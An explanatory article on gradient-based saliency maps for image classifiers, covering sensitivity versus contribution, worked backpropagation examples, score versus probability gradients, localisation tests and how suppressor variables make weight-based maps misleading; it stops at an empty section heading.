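# Gradient-based saliency maps and how they fail in deep networks

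## What a saliency map is and what it claims

A saliency map is a picture meant to explain a model's output by showing how important each part of the input was. If an image classifier labels a photograph "rooster", the map gives each pixel a number, and software usually draws these numbers as a heatmap. Saliency maps can also score the words of a text or the columns of a table. Gradient-based methods compute the numbers by sending a signal backwards through the network, from the output to the input. They usually need only one or a few such passes, so they take little compute, which is a large part of their appeal.

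Engineers mostly want these maps to check that a model uses the relevant parts of an image. In a typical example, *CottonLeafVision* (2026), which describes a classifier for cotton leaf diseases, reports that the heatmap highlights the diseased part of a leaf and concludes that "the model is processing the images properly" and ignoring the background. Other researchers use maps to look for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a classifier that recognised boats by the water around them and trains by the rails. Medical scans also contain artefacts unrelated to the disease, and in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), Samek, Montavon and colleagues hope that explanations will expose a model's reliance on them before a diagnostic tool does harm. All these uses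 assume that the map describes what the network computed.

### From pixels to class scores

A classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values and returns one number for each class, called the class score or logit. Samek and colleagues interpret this score as the amount of evidence for or against the class. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Explanation methods usually work on the score, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) define the function to be explained as the score in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The probability is harder to explain because the probability of "dog" can rise merely when the score for "cat" falls.

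The simplest classifier is a weighted sum. Stanford CS231n (2025), a course on computer vision, teaches it with an image of four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. To get the dog score, the classifier multiplies these values by the weights 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, adds up the products, and adds a constant of 3.2, called the bias. The result is 437.9. Other weights and biases give −96.8 for cat and 60.75 for ship, so the classifier picks dog, which has the highest score. (The slide prints 61.95 for ship, which leaves out the bias.)

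A deep network stacks many layers of weighted sums, with a nonlinear step after most of them. Without that step, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. The most common choice is ReLU, the function max(0, t), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

Networks for images also use convolution. A small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the image, and the network computes a weighted sum at each position. These sums form a feature map, which has high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply their own filters to the feature maps of earlier ones. Convolution still computes weighted sums, so a network made of convolutions and ReLUs is piecewise linear. As long as a change to the image switches no ReLU on or off, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a bias, as in the four-pixel classifier. Switching a ReLU moves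 the image into another linear region, where the pixels have different weights.

### Backpropagation

To find those local weights, software uses backpropagation, which is the chain rule of calculus applied from the output backwards. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show it:

- z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1
- z₂ = x₁ − 3x₂
- S = 3·ReLU(z₁) − 2·ReLU(z₂)

At the input (2, 1), the forward pass gives z₁ = 4 and z₂ = −1. The second ReLU outputs 0, and the score S is 12. The backward pass starts at S with the value 1 and multiplies it by the outgoing weights, which gives 3 for the first hidden unit and −2 for the second. The 3 passes through the first ReLU, which was on, but the second ReLU was off, so the −2 becomes 0. Multiplying by the first-layer weights then gives 3 × 2 = 6 for x₁ and 3 × 1 = 3 for x₂. The input gradient is therefore (6, 3), so raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the score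 by 0.6.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the same calculation in terms of paths. Each path from an input to the score contributes the product of the weights and ReLU slopes along it, and the derivative is the sum of these products over all paths. Several alternatives to the plain gradient change only what happens at the ReLUs.

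Training also uses backpropagation, but to differentiate the loss, a measure of the network's error on the training examples, with respect to the weights. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed and the input varies.

### Sensitivity, contribution and localisation

Someone looking at a heatmap may want to know which small changes to the input would move the class score. The input gradient measures this sensitivity exactly. Simonyan and colleagues used it in 2014 to build the first well-known saliency maps for deep image classifiers. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the gradient as the relative difference that a tiny change in each pixel would make, and calls it debatable whether importance should be measured by such tiny changes.

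The person may instead want to know how much each feature contributed to the score. Measuring contribution requires a baseline, a reference input such as a black image, because a pixel's contribution is relative to some other value it could have had. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is measured in units of output.

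In a linear classifier a pixel's contribution is its weight times its distance from the baseline. The dog score from the four-pixel image already shows how far the answers can diverge:

| Pixel | Value | Gradient of the dog score | Contribution, black baseline (0) | Contribution, white baseline (255) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56 | 1.5 | 84.0 | −298.5 |
| 2 | 231 | 1.3 | 300.3 | −31.2 |
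| 3 | 24 | 2.1 | 50.4 | −485.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third pixel has the largest gradient, but the second contributes most when measured against a black baseline. Against a white baseline, the second pixel contributes little because it is already nearly white. All of these numbers are correct, and since the classifier is linear, the differences between them don't come from depth or curvature.

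Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" and contribution "global", and illustrate the difference with an investment example. Suppose a model predicts future capital as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, and an investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The prediction is more sensitive to the second investment, so the next dollar should go there. But the first investment contributes more to the predicted capital, $105,000 compared with $10,000 from the second.

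*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that, for piecewise-linear functions, a saliency map cannot in general both depend only on the linear piece that the input lies in, as a gradient does, and account for the whole score. This is because a linear function of D inputs has D + 1 parameters (D weights and a bias), but a map has only D values.

Localisation means finding where the object is, which a person can do without a network. It differs from both sensitivity and contribution, so the region a heatmap highlights need not be the object, though many readers expect it to be. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) illustrates this with a photograph of a rooster partly covered by yellow flowers, which a network labels correctly. Changing the flower pixels in the right way would uncover more of the rooster and most probably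 raise the score, so a sensitivity map would mark the flowers. The contribution map marks the red comb and wattle, while an annotator asked for the rooster would outline the whole bird. The claim about the flowers is an argument rather than a measurement, and it fits the gradient only loosely, since an infinitesimal change would not uncover any of the rooster.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) tested what their maps showed by editing the images. They studied a Fisher vector classifier, an older design than the deep network, trained on the 9,963 photographs of the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score into contributions layer by layer, working backwards. On some horse photographs the map highlighted the lower left corner, where a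 tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. Cutting the tag out significantly weakened the "horse" decision, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from car to horse. A deep network trained for the same task relied on the horse and rider, and its decision hardly changed when the tag was removed.

The map with the bright corner fails to locate the horse, but it correctly shows which pixels contributed to the model's output. Anyone who had insisted on a heatmap that covers the horse would have discarded this useful map.

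### Convex in the input, convex in the weights

A convex function has a graph shaped like a bowl, so a straight line between any two points on the graph never dips below it. A concave function has a graph shaped like an upside-down bowl. A function whose graph is a flat plane is both convex and concave. The class score of an ordinary deep network, as a function of its input, is neither, because its graph has both hills and hollows.

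Convexity matters here because it lets a slope at one point constrain the function everywhere. Boyd, in *Subgradients*, writes the basic inequality for a convex function f as

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)ᵀ(y − x),

where ∇f(x) is the gradient at x. In words, the tangent plane at any point lies on or below the whole graph. Now let x be a photograph and y the black image, with every pixel at zero. The inequality turns into a statement about contribution: gradient times input, summed over all pixels, is at least as large as the difference in score between the photograph and the black image. For a concave score it is at most that difference, and for a linear score it is equal to it. For a score that is neither convex nor concave there is no such guarantee in either direction.

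A network can be made convex in its input by constraining its weights, as Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016) did in *Input Convex Neural Networks*. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) explains that all weights after the first layer must be non-negative, except those on direct connections from the input. This works because a non-negative sum of convex functions is convex, and applying ReLU to a convex function keeps it convex. Ordinary training does not constrain the weights in this way.

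The weight −2 makes the score of the small network above non-convex. At the input (−1, 0), both ReLUs are off, and the score and its gradient are both 0. If the score were convex, a zero gradient would guarantee that no other input scores lower, but (0.5, 0) scores −1. The score also rises to 5 at (2, 0), and the gradient at (−1, 0) doesn't indicate either change.

People often confuse this with the non-convexity of the training loss in the weights, where the training examples stay fixed and the weights vary. Lecture notes from Duke University explain that training a linear classifier with the usual loss is a convex problem, so all its solutions reach the same minimum error, while a neural network's output is not convex in its parameters. A symmetry shows why the loss is not convex. Exchanging the two hidden units of the small network, along with their weights, leaves every score the same,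 so both settings have the same loss. The network halfway between them has two identical hidden units and will usually have a higher loss, which a convex loss would not allow. Networks that are convex in the input have the same symmetry, so convexity in the input does not make the loss convex in the weights.

Because the score is non-convex in the input, the gradient at one photograph gives limited information about the score elsewhere. The training loss is also non-convex in the weights, so retraining from a new random start can produce a different model. In their rooster paper, Samek and colleagues cite cases in which equally accurate models relied on largely different features. If a saliency map changes after retraining, both maps may therefore be correct descriptions of different models.

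### Faithfulness and class sensitivity

A saliency map is faithful if it matches what the model computes, whether or not it looks sensible to a person. The map of the source tag was faithful even though it looked absurd. A sensible appearance is very weak evidence that the cotton-leaf heatmap is faithful. *CottonLeafVision* provides better evidence by showing that covering diseased parts of the leaf lowered the model's accuracy.

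There is no ground truth for checking whether a saliency map is faithful to the network. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives an example. A network labels a photograph of a dog beside a book as "greyhound", with a probability of 35%, and Grad-CAM, a method that weights feature maps by their gradients, highlights only the area of the book. The map may be wrong, or the network may have used the book, and we can't tell which by looking at the picture.

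There is no answer key for which pixels a network relied on, and regions drawn by human annotators are an unreliable substitute. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) compared heatmaps with tumour regions on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with brain tumours. They trained one network normally and another with an extra objective that favours heatmaps that move with the image when it is cropped or flipped. The brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the tumour 36% of the time with the extra objective and 27% without it.

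The researchers then removed pixels in order of supposed importance and recorded the probability of the class. They also did the reverse, restoring pixels to an uninformative image. The new network scored better than the old one on restoring (0.78 against 0.73, where higher is better) but worse on removal (0.41 against 0.36, where lower is better). Both scored 0.57 on a test that removes whole regions. Although the heatmaps had moved noticeably towards the tumours, the study gives no reason to think they became more faithful. It doesn't show that they became less faithful either, because the differences are small and come from a single random seed.

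A saliency method is class-sensitive if it produces different maps for different classes on the same image. For example, if a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and the network uses different evidence for each, the maps for "dog" and "cat" should differ.

A method can also do well on tests of location and pixel removal while being largely independent of the model. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which proposes a variant of Grad-CAM, therefore adds the parameter randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018. The tester replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and recomputes the map for the same image. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the network learned.

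## The gradient of the class score

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013, usually cited with its 2014 workshop date), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the score of one class. They trained a single convolutional network on the 1.2 million photographs of the ImageNet challenge, a yearly competition with 1,000 object classes.

### From a linear model to a photograph

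They start with the score that a linear classifier gives class c,

S_c(I) = w_cᵀI + b_c,

where I is the image as a list of numbers, w_c the weights and b_c the bias. In such a model, they argue, the size of a weight gives the importance of its pixel. This is sensitivity, not contribution.

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, so they approximate it with a linear model near the photograph I₀. The tool is the first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve by its tangent:

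S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + wᵀ(I − I₀), where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

The vector w is the input gradient, and one backward pass computes it. It corresponds to w_c in the linear model, but it applies only to this photograph.

Simonyan and colleagues turn w into a picture in three further steps. First, they take the absolute value of every derivative. A colour pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and they keep the largest absolute value, so a pixel with derivatives 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4 gets the value 0.9. Finally, they repeat the calculation on ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph and average the ten maps.

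Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so the map no longer shows whether more green would raise or lower the score. Averaging magnitudes across crops can also make a pixel bright when it has no effect on the average score. If its derivative is +1 in one crop and −1 in the other, the two maps average to 1. That could happen with a linear classifier too. Still, dropping the sign seems to help in practice. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that plain gradient methods consistently depended on absolute values, while methods that integrate gradients depended on them less.

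Simonyan and colleagues interpret the finished map as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most, which follows from the definition of a derivative. They also expect these pixels to lie on the object, but this is a guess about trained networks that needs to be tested.

They cite an earlier paper that used gradients to explain single predictions, *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2010), as a precursor. Its "explanation vector" is the derivative of the class probability at one input, and Baehrens and colleagues applied it to older kinds of classifier. In one experiment, a model predicted whether a chemical compound causes mutations. Epoxides, a group of atoms found in some molecules, generally make a compound more likely to cause mutations, and the gradients for this feature were mostly positive. In steroids that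 contain an epoxide, however, almost all the gradients were just below zero. Chemists already knew that steroids are immune to this effect. A single ranking of features for the whole dataset would have hidden this exception.

### Why the score and not the probability

Simonyan and colleagues differentiate the class score rather than the softmax probability. They explain this choice in their section on generating an artificial image that maximises a class's score. They wanted the image to show that class, and an image can also raise the probability by lowering the scores of other classes. When they maximised the probability instead, the images were less clear.

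The same reasoning carries over to saliency maps, as the derivative of softmax shows. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive it in full, and it can be written as

∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (∂S_c/∂x − Σᵢ pᵢ ∂Sᵢ/∂x),

where pᵢ is the probability of class i. The bracket holds the gradient of the chosen class minus a weighted average of the gradients of all classes. A pixel can therefore light up in a "dog" map only because it counts against "cat".

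The bracket also shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident, because the chosen class then makes up almost all of the average. In the four-pixel classifier, the dog score is about 377 points higher than the ship score, so the derivatives of the dog probability are around 10⁻¹⁶⁴. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero, so the map is blank.

Lerma and Lucas nevertheless favour the probability for methods that don't suffer from vanishing gradients, mainly because adding the same amount to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) extend this argument by adding an arbitrary function g of the input to every score. The probabilities for every image stay the same, but the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.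 They conclude that individual score gradients "are meaningless on their own".

That conclusion is too strong if the goal is to find what moves this particular score, since the gradient gives this correctly for both networks. But it does matter for explaining why the network preferred dog to cat. For that, one can differentiate the difference between the two scores, in which g cancels.

Srinivas and Fleuret also ask why the gradients of ordinary networks look so orderly when they could look like anything. They hypothesize that the class scores also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. When they trained networks to make this implicit model match the data better, the gradients became more structured and more useful as explanations. Making the match worse had the opposite effect. If they are right, an orderly gradient map may partly reflect what dogs look like, and not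 only what the network uses to tell dogs from cats.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice between explaining the class score and explaining the class probability as debated. In the backdoor benchmark, the results of gradient methods varied considerably between the two, but explaining the score gave better localisation.

### A network worked by hand

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and no biases is enough to show what the gradient reports:

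- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)
- S = 2h₁ + 5h₂

At the input (1, 1), the first unit receives 2 and outputs 2. The second receives −1 and outputs 0, so the score is 2 × 2 = 4. In the backward pass, only the first unit passes the gradient on. It contributes 2 × 1 to the derivative with respect to each input, so the gradient is (2, 2).

Now suppose x₁ rises to 3. The first unit receives 4, the second receives 1 and switches on, and the score is 2 × 4 + 5 × 1 = 13. The backward signal now passes through both units, so the gradient is 2 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 7 for x₁ and 2 × 1 + 5 × (−2) = −8 for x₂.

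| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Gradient | Gradient times input | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 4 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 4 |
| (3, 1) | 4 | 1 | 13 | (7, −8) | (21, −8) | 13 |

The value of x₂ is the same in both rows, but its derivative changes from 2 to −8. Someone who saw only the absolute values would conclude that x₂ had become four times as important and would miss that increasing it now lowers the class score.

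The gradient changes because the network is not linear. The score is still convex in the input, because both output weights are positive, so a tangent never overestimates it. For example, the tangent at (1, 1) gives a score of 8 at (3, 1), where the true score is 13.

### Gradient times input, and what biases change

In both rows of the table, gradient times input adds up exactly to the score. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* proves that this holds for every ReLU network without biases. The proof uses the fact that doubling every input doubles every signal in the network, including the score, without switching any ReLU on or off. The score therefore grows in a straight line from 0 at the all-zero input, so the slope along that line times the distance equals the score. Sarpong and Commey write that gradient times input accounts for the whole score only when the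 model is linear. The two-unit network shows that this condition is too strict.

The individual shares can be wrong even when their total is correct. At (3, 1), gradient times input assigns 21 points to x₁. But setting x₁ to zero gives the input (0, 1), whose score is 2, so the score falls by 11, not 21. The second unit switches off as x₁ falls to zero, and the gradient at (3, 1) does not reflect this. The share for x₂ is correct here because setting x₂ to zero switches no unit on or off and raises the score by exactly 8.

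Biases also prevent gradient times input from summing to the score. Suppose the second unit gets a bias of 2 and becomes ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 2). At (1, 1) its input is now 1, so it is on, the score is 9, and the gradient is (7, −8). Gradient times input sums to −1, which is 10 less than the score. The bias accounts for the difference, because its value is 2 and the score rises by 5 for each increase of 1 in the bias.

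*Full-Gradient Representation* proves the general rule that the score equals the gradient times the input, plus a sum over every bias in the network of its value times the derivative of the score with respect to it. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) checks this identity numerically and finds that the two sides agree to within rounding error, about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The bias terms need not be small. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which subtract running averages from the signals and so act as extra biases. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these extra biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

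The plain gradient does not depend on some biases. For example, adding 1,000 to the score of every image changes neither the gradient nor gradient times input.

Gradient times input takes zero as its baseline, so it also depends on which colour zero represents. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks for handwritten digits that compute the same function, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their gradient maps were identical, but their maps of gradient times input differed. Similarly, subtracting 1 from both inputs of the two-unit network and adjusting its biases to compensate changes the input (3, 1) to (2, 0). The score is still 13 and the gradient is still (7, −8), but gradient times input is now (14, 0), so the share of x₂ goes from −8 to 0. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on images centred on zero, so a pixel of average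 colour would get almost no credit, however much the score depended on it.

### The localisation test

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether bright pixels lie on the object by entering their maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Each program submitted five class labels per photograph, with a box for each (ImageNet, 2013). An answer was correct if at least one label was right and its box overlapped the true one by more than 50%.

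For each of the five most likely classes, they used the brightest 5% of pixels in the saliency map to learn the colours of the object and the darkest 30% to learn the colours of the background. GraphCut, a standard segmentation program, then divided the photograph by colour, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of foreground. A box drawn around the bright pixels alone could have been too small, because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as the head of a dog.

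The saliency method, trained only on class labels, had an error of 46.4%. The winner, *OverFeat* (2013), reached 29.9% with a network trained on boxes drawn by people. According to ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013), these two teams were the only entrants. A more informative comparison is with the Simonyan group's entry from the year before, which was trained on boxes and had an error of 50.0% on the same data.

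Some of the 46.4% error comes from misclassification rather than from the map. The group's single network left the right class out of its five guesses for 17.7% of photographs, and these count as errors wherever the box is drawn. If the localisation entry used that network, it got the label right but the box wrong for roughly 29% of photographs, or about a third of those it labelled correctly.

So the gradient carries information about where the object is. How much is harder to say, because objects in ImageNet tend to be large and central. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, compare methods on another network, GoogLeNet, with the correct class given in advance. Boxes based on the gradient had an error of 41.7%. A fixed rectangle in the middle of the picture, covering half its area, had an error of 46.3%. The gradient beats a box that ignores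 the photograph, but only by 4.6 percentage points. (The contest figure of 46.4% comes from a different network and a harder task, so its closeness to the fixed rectangle means nothing.)

The contest result is not evidence that each bright pixel matters to the network. The segmentation needed only a sample of pixels mostly on the object, and it used colour to fill in the rest. Gradient maps tend to look speckled, and many of the brightest pixels could have been irrelevant without changing the bounding box.

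### What the gradient does guarantee

For an infinitesimal change to the input, the gradient gives the exact change in the score, however deep the network is and whatever it has learned, provided that the score has a derivative at that input. In a ReLU network, this also holds for larger changes, up to the point where a unit switches on or off. In the two-unit network, as x₁ increases from (1, 1), the score rises with a slope of 2 until x₁ reaches 2. The slope is then 7, so by x₁ = 3 the score has risen by 9, while the gradient at (1, 1) gives a rise of only 4. At the switch itself, the slopes on the two sides differ and the score has no derivative, so software picks a value by convention, usually by treating the unit as off.

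*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) defends input gradients on this ground, calling them "necessarily faithful to the model" and suggesting the name "first-order explanations". Baehrens and colleagues had also already argued that the gradient follows the model by definition, so if the model is wrong, the explanation will reflect the error. Ross and colleagues differentiate probabilities and their logarithms rather than scores, but the argument applies to scores too.

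Their best evidence comes from changing the gradients and observing how the network's behavior changes. They put a small grey square in a corner of each training image of a handwritten digit, and the shade of the square indicated the digit. In the test images the shades were random. An ordinary network got 99.6% right in training and 55% in the test, and its gradients highlighted the square. They then trained the network again with a penalty on any gradient inside the squares, and test accuracy returned to about 96%, the level of a network trained on clean digits. If the gradients had been unrelated to what the network used, suppressing them should not have stopped it from relying on the square.

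Ross and colleagues also describe two limits of gradients as explanations. Individual pixels often mean little to a person, so a faithful list of their derivatives can still be hard to interpret. The gradient can also be zero far from the boundary between two classes, even for features that the prediction depends on.

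## How learned weights highlight irrelevant features

Simonyan and colleagues started from the premise that the size of a weight in a linear classifier gives the importance of its pixel. A linear model is a good test of this because its gradient is the same at every input and describes the score exactly. If its weights still highlight features unrelated to the target, non-convexity can't be the cause.

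### A feature that cancels noise

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example from brain recording. One channel picks up a signal s that researchers want to detect, mixed with interference d, such as the heartbeat. A second channel picks up only the interference:

- x₁ = s + d
- x₂ = d

Let s be 1 for class A and −1 for class B. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals s, so a linear model with weights 1 and −1 makes no errors:

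| Class | s | d | x₁ | x₂ | Score x₁ − x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| A | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| B | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The second channel has the same values in both classes, so x₂ alone doesn't help predict the class. But the gradient is (1, −1), so a map of absolute values marks both channels equally. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable. It has no statistical relation to the target, but it improves predictions because it carries information about the noise in another feature.

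Faulty training doesn't explain this either. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) use almost the same example in *Learning how to explain neural networks* and point out that fitting such a model is a convex problem, so training converges to these weights.

Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't remove the interference. For the first row of the table, it gives (4, −3), which correctly adds up to the score of 1. But 3 of the 4 points for x₁ come from the interference, as do all of the −3 points for x₂. These contributions cancel when the model adds the products, but the map shows each product separately. Kindermans and colleagues attribute the noise in such maps to these uncancelled contributions.

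A suppressor can get a larger weight than the informative feature. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages 0 in both. The noise in the first channel is on average −2 times the second channel, so the best linear classifier cancels it by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. Yet the second channel's correlation with the class is only 0.04, compared with 0.83 for the first channel and 0.92 for the weighted sum of the two.

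*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the general formula for two features with normally distributed noise. The suppressor's weight divided by the informative feature's weight is −c·s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. The ratio depends only on the noise, so it can't be used to measure how informative either feature is about the class.

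Suppressors could easily occur in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a blood marker for a disease that is equally common in men and women. If the marker's normal level differs between the sexes, a model can diagnose more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex. Sex then gets a large weight, and a clinician may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease. Similarly, parts of a photograph's background can reveal the lighting, which a model can use to correct the brightness of the object.

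### From weights to patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish between a filter, which extracts the signal from the data, and a pattern, which shows where in the data the signal is present. A model's weights are a filter. For a linear model with one output, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each input with that output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together across the dataset. In the first example, the output is s. The first channel contains s and the second is independent of it, so the pattern is (1, 0). Computing the pattern requires data as well as the model, because the weights alone don't determine the covariance.

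They tested this on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels in an 8-by-8 grid. Each recording was 10% signal, 60% interference from a single source and 30% other noise. The weights of a plain linear classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the signal's true pattern. Penalties on the weights, which researchers often add to make models simpler, raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty. Even so, all the classifiers had large weights in a corner of the grid that contained no signal. The patterns computed from the same classifiers had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 with the true one.

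Kindermans and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks. Each neuron computes a weighted sum before its ReLU, so it has a filter, and its pattern can be estimated from its inputs across many training images. A ReLU blocks negative values, so the weights need to cancel noise only when the neuron is on. For this reason, the researchers estimate separate patterns for inputs that turn the neuron on and inputs that leave it off. PatternNet runs backpropagation with the patterns in place of the weights to show the signal the network detected. PatternAttribution uses each weight multiplied by its pattern value to show how much the signal contributed. In the two-channel example, both methods give the second channel zero.

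To test the estimates on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the researchers subtracted the estimated signal from each neuron's input and checked how well the remainder could predict the neuron's output. The better the estimate, the less accurate this prediction should be. In the higher layers, the weights gave hardly better estimates than random directions, while the learned patterns did much better. This suggests that many weights in deep networks also serve to cancel noise. The comparison favours the patterns because the researchers derived them from this same criterion, although they measured the results on new images.

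A second test replaced each image's patches with their average colours, in the order given by the map. The network's confidence fell fastest with PatternAttribution's ordering. A simpler version, with a single pattern per neuron, did worse than using the weights themselves.

### Benchmarks with known suppressors

Wilming and colleagues scored explanation methods on artificial 8-by-8 images where they knew which pixels were related to the class. The signal occupied two patches on the left and the interference occupied two at the top, so they overlapped in the upper left corner. For each of several signal strengths, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images and trained linear classifiers on them. The score was the probability that a map ranks a randomly chosen class-related pixel above an unrelated one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect map gets 1.

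With the strongest signal, the classifiers were nearly perfect, but several explanation methods scored only about 0.6, including LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs around one input. PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored close to 1. On single images, the plain gradient ranked next, but it also marked the upper right corner, which contained only interference.

The pattern methods had an advantage because in this data a pixel counts as important if it covaries with the class, and these methods estimate something close to that covariance. Their maps for single images also barely resembled the images and closely matched the methods' average maps, so the maps may describe the training data more than the individual prediction.

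In the 2023 paper, Wilming and colleagues calculated the importance scores that a range of methods produce for the two-feature problem. LIME gives the suppressor a nonzero score, and so does SHAP, a widely used method that averages a feature's effect over combinations of other features. The methods that give the suppressor a score of exactly zero all use statistics of the training data.

Similar problems appear with non-linear data. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, hid shapes made of four blocks in noisy 64-by-64 images and trained a linear model and two kinds of neural network to classify them. In one task, images belonged to one class if two shapes were both brighter or both darker than the background, and to the other if one was brighter and one darker. Smoothing the noise made neighbouring pixels correlated, which turned some background pixels into suppressors. Clark and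 colleagues tested sixteen explanation methods and found that popular ones often did not significantly outperform random maps or edge detectors, which ignore the model.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a non-linear example that is small enough to work by hand. There are two signals, s₁ and s₂, and the class depends on whether their product is positive. The inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, so the ideal score is

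(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂.

The score's gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is −1, the gradient is (−1, 2, 3), so the suppressor x₃ gets the largest value. As in the linear example, x₃ gets its gradient because the model uses it to cancel d, even though this score is neither convex nor concave.

The PatternLocal method first fits a linear model around one input, as LIME does, and then uses nearby training data to convert the model's weights into a pattern. It gave x₃ almost no importance, and it consistently outperformed the other methods tested on the XAI-TRIS images. It needs enough training examples near the input, which are hard to find when inputs have many dimensions, so in practice it works with groups of pixels or other simplified features.

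### Faithful to the model, misleading about the data

A defender of gradient maps can reply that the model does use x₂. If x₂ rises by 1 while x₁ stays the same, the score falls by 1, as the gradient predicts. On this view, the map describes the model correctly and is wrong only as a description of the data. Removal tests support this reply, since Wilming and colleagues show that deleting the suppressor worsens the model's predictions.

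This reply is correct, but it is a better defense of the gradient than of the saliency map. In the data, x₂ never changes alone, because x₁ contains the same interference. When the interference rises by 1, both channels rise by 1, and their effects on the score cancel. The opposite signs in the gradient (1, −1) show this cancellation, but taking absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues do, removes them.

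Wilming and colleagues believe that users usually take a map as a claim about the data, that the highlighted features are related to the target, but they have no survey to support this. It is plausible in medicine and science, where readers tend to interpret a highlighted brain region as a sign or even a cause of the disease. An engineer debugging a classifier is more likely to want the claim about the model, which the gradient does support. A doctor who sees that a model relies on a feature unrelated to the disease can also make the opposite mistake and reject a model that works well.

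Even engineers need to know about the data before they can act on a map. If the map highlights the background, the gradient alone can't show whether the background is a shortcut, like the source tag on the horse photographs, or a suppressor that the model uses to correct for lighting. Removing the model's reliance on a shortcut should help it on new data, but removing its reliance on a useful suppressor would make it less accurate.

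Image classifiers do use backgrounds. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, asked online workers which visual features belonged to the object in a photograph, and then added noise to different regions. For the class "drake", noise on features outside the bird lowered a standard network's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on the bird's features lowered it by less than 5%. A saliency map that highlighted a drake's surroundings could therefore accurately describe that network.

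No one knows how often suppressors distort maps of real photographs. Wilming and colleagues say the effect is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between applications.

### Feature leakage

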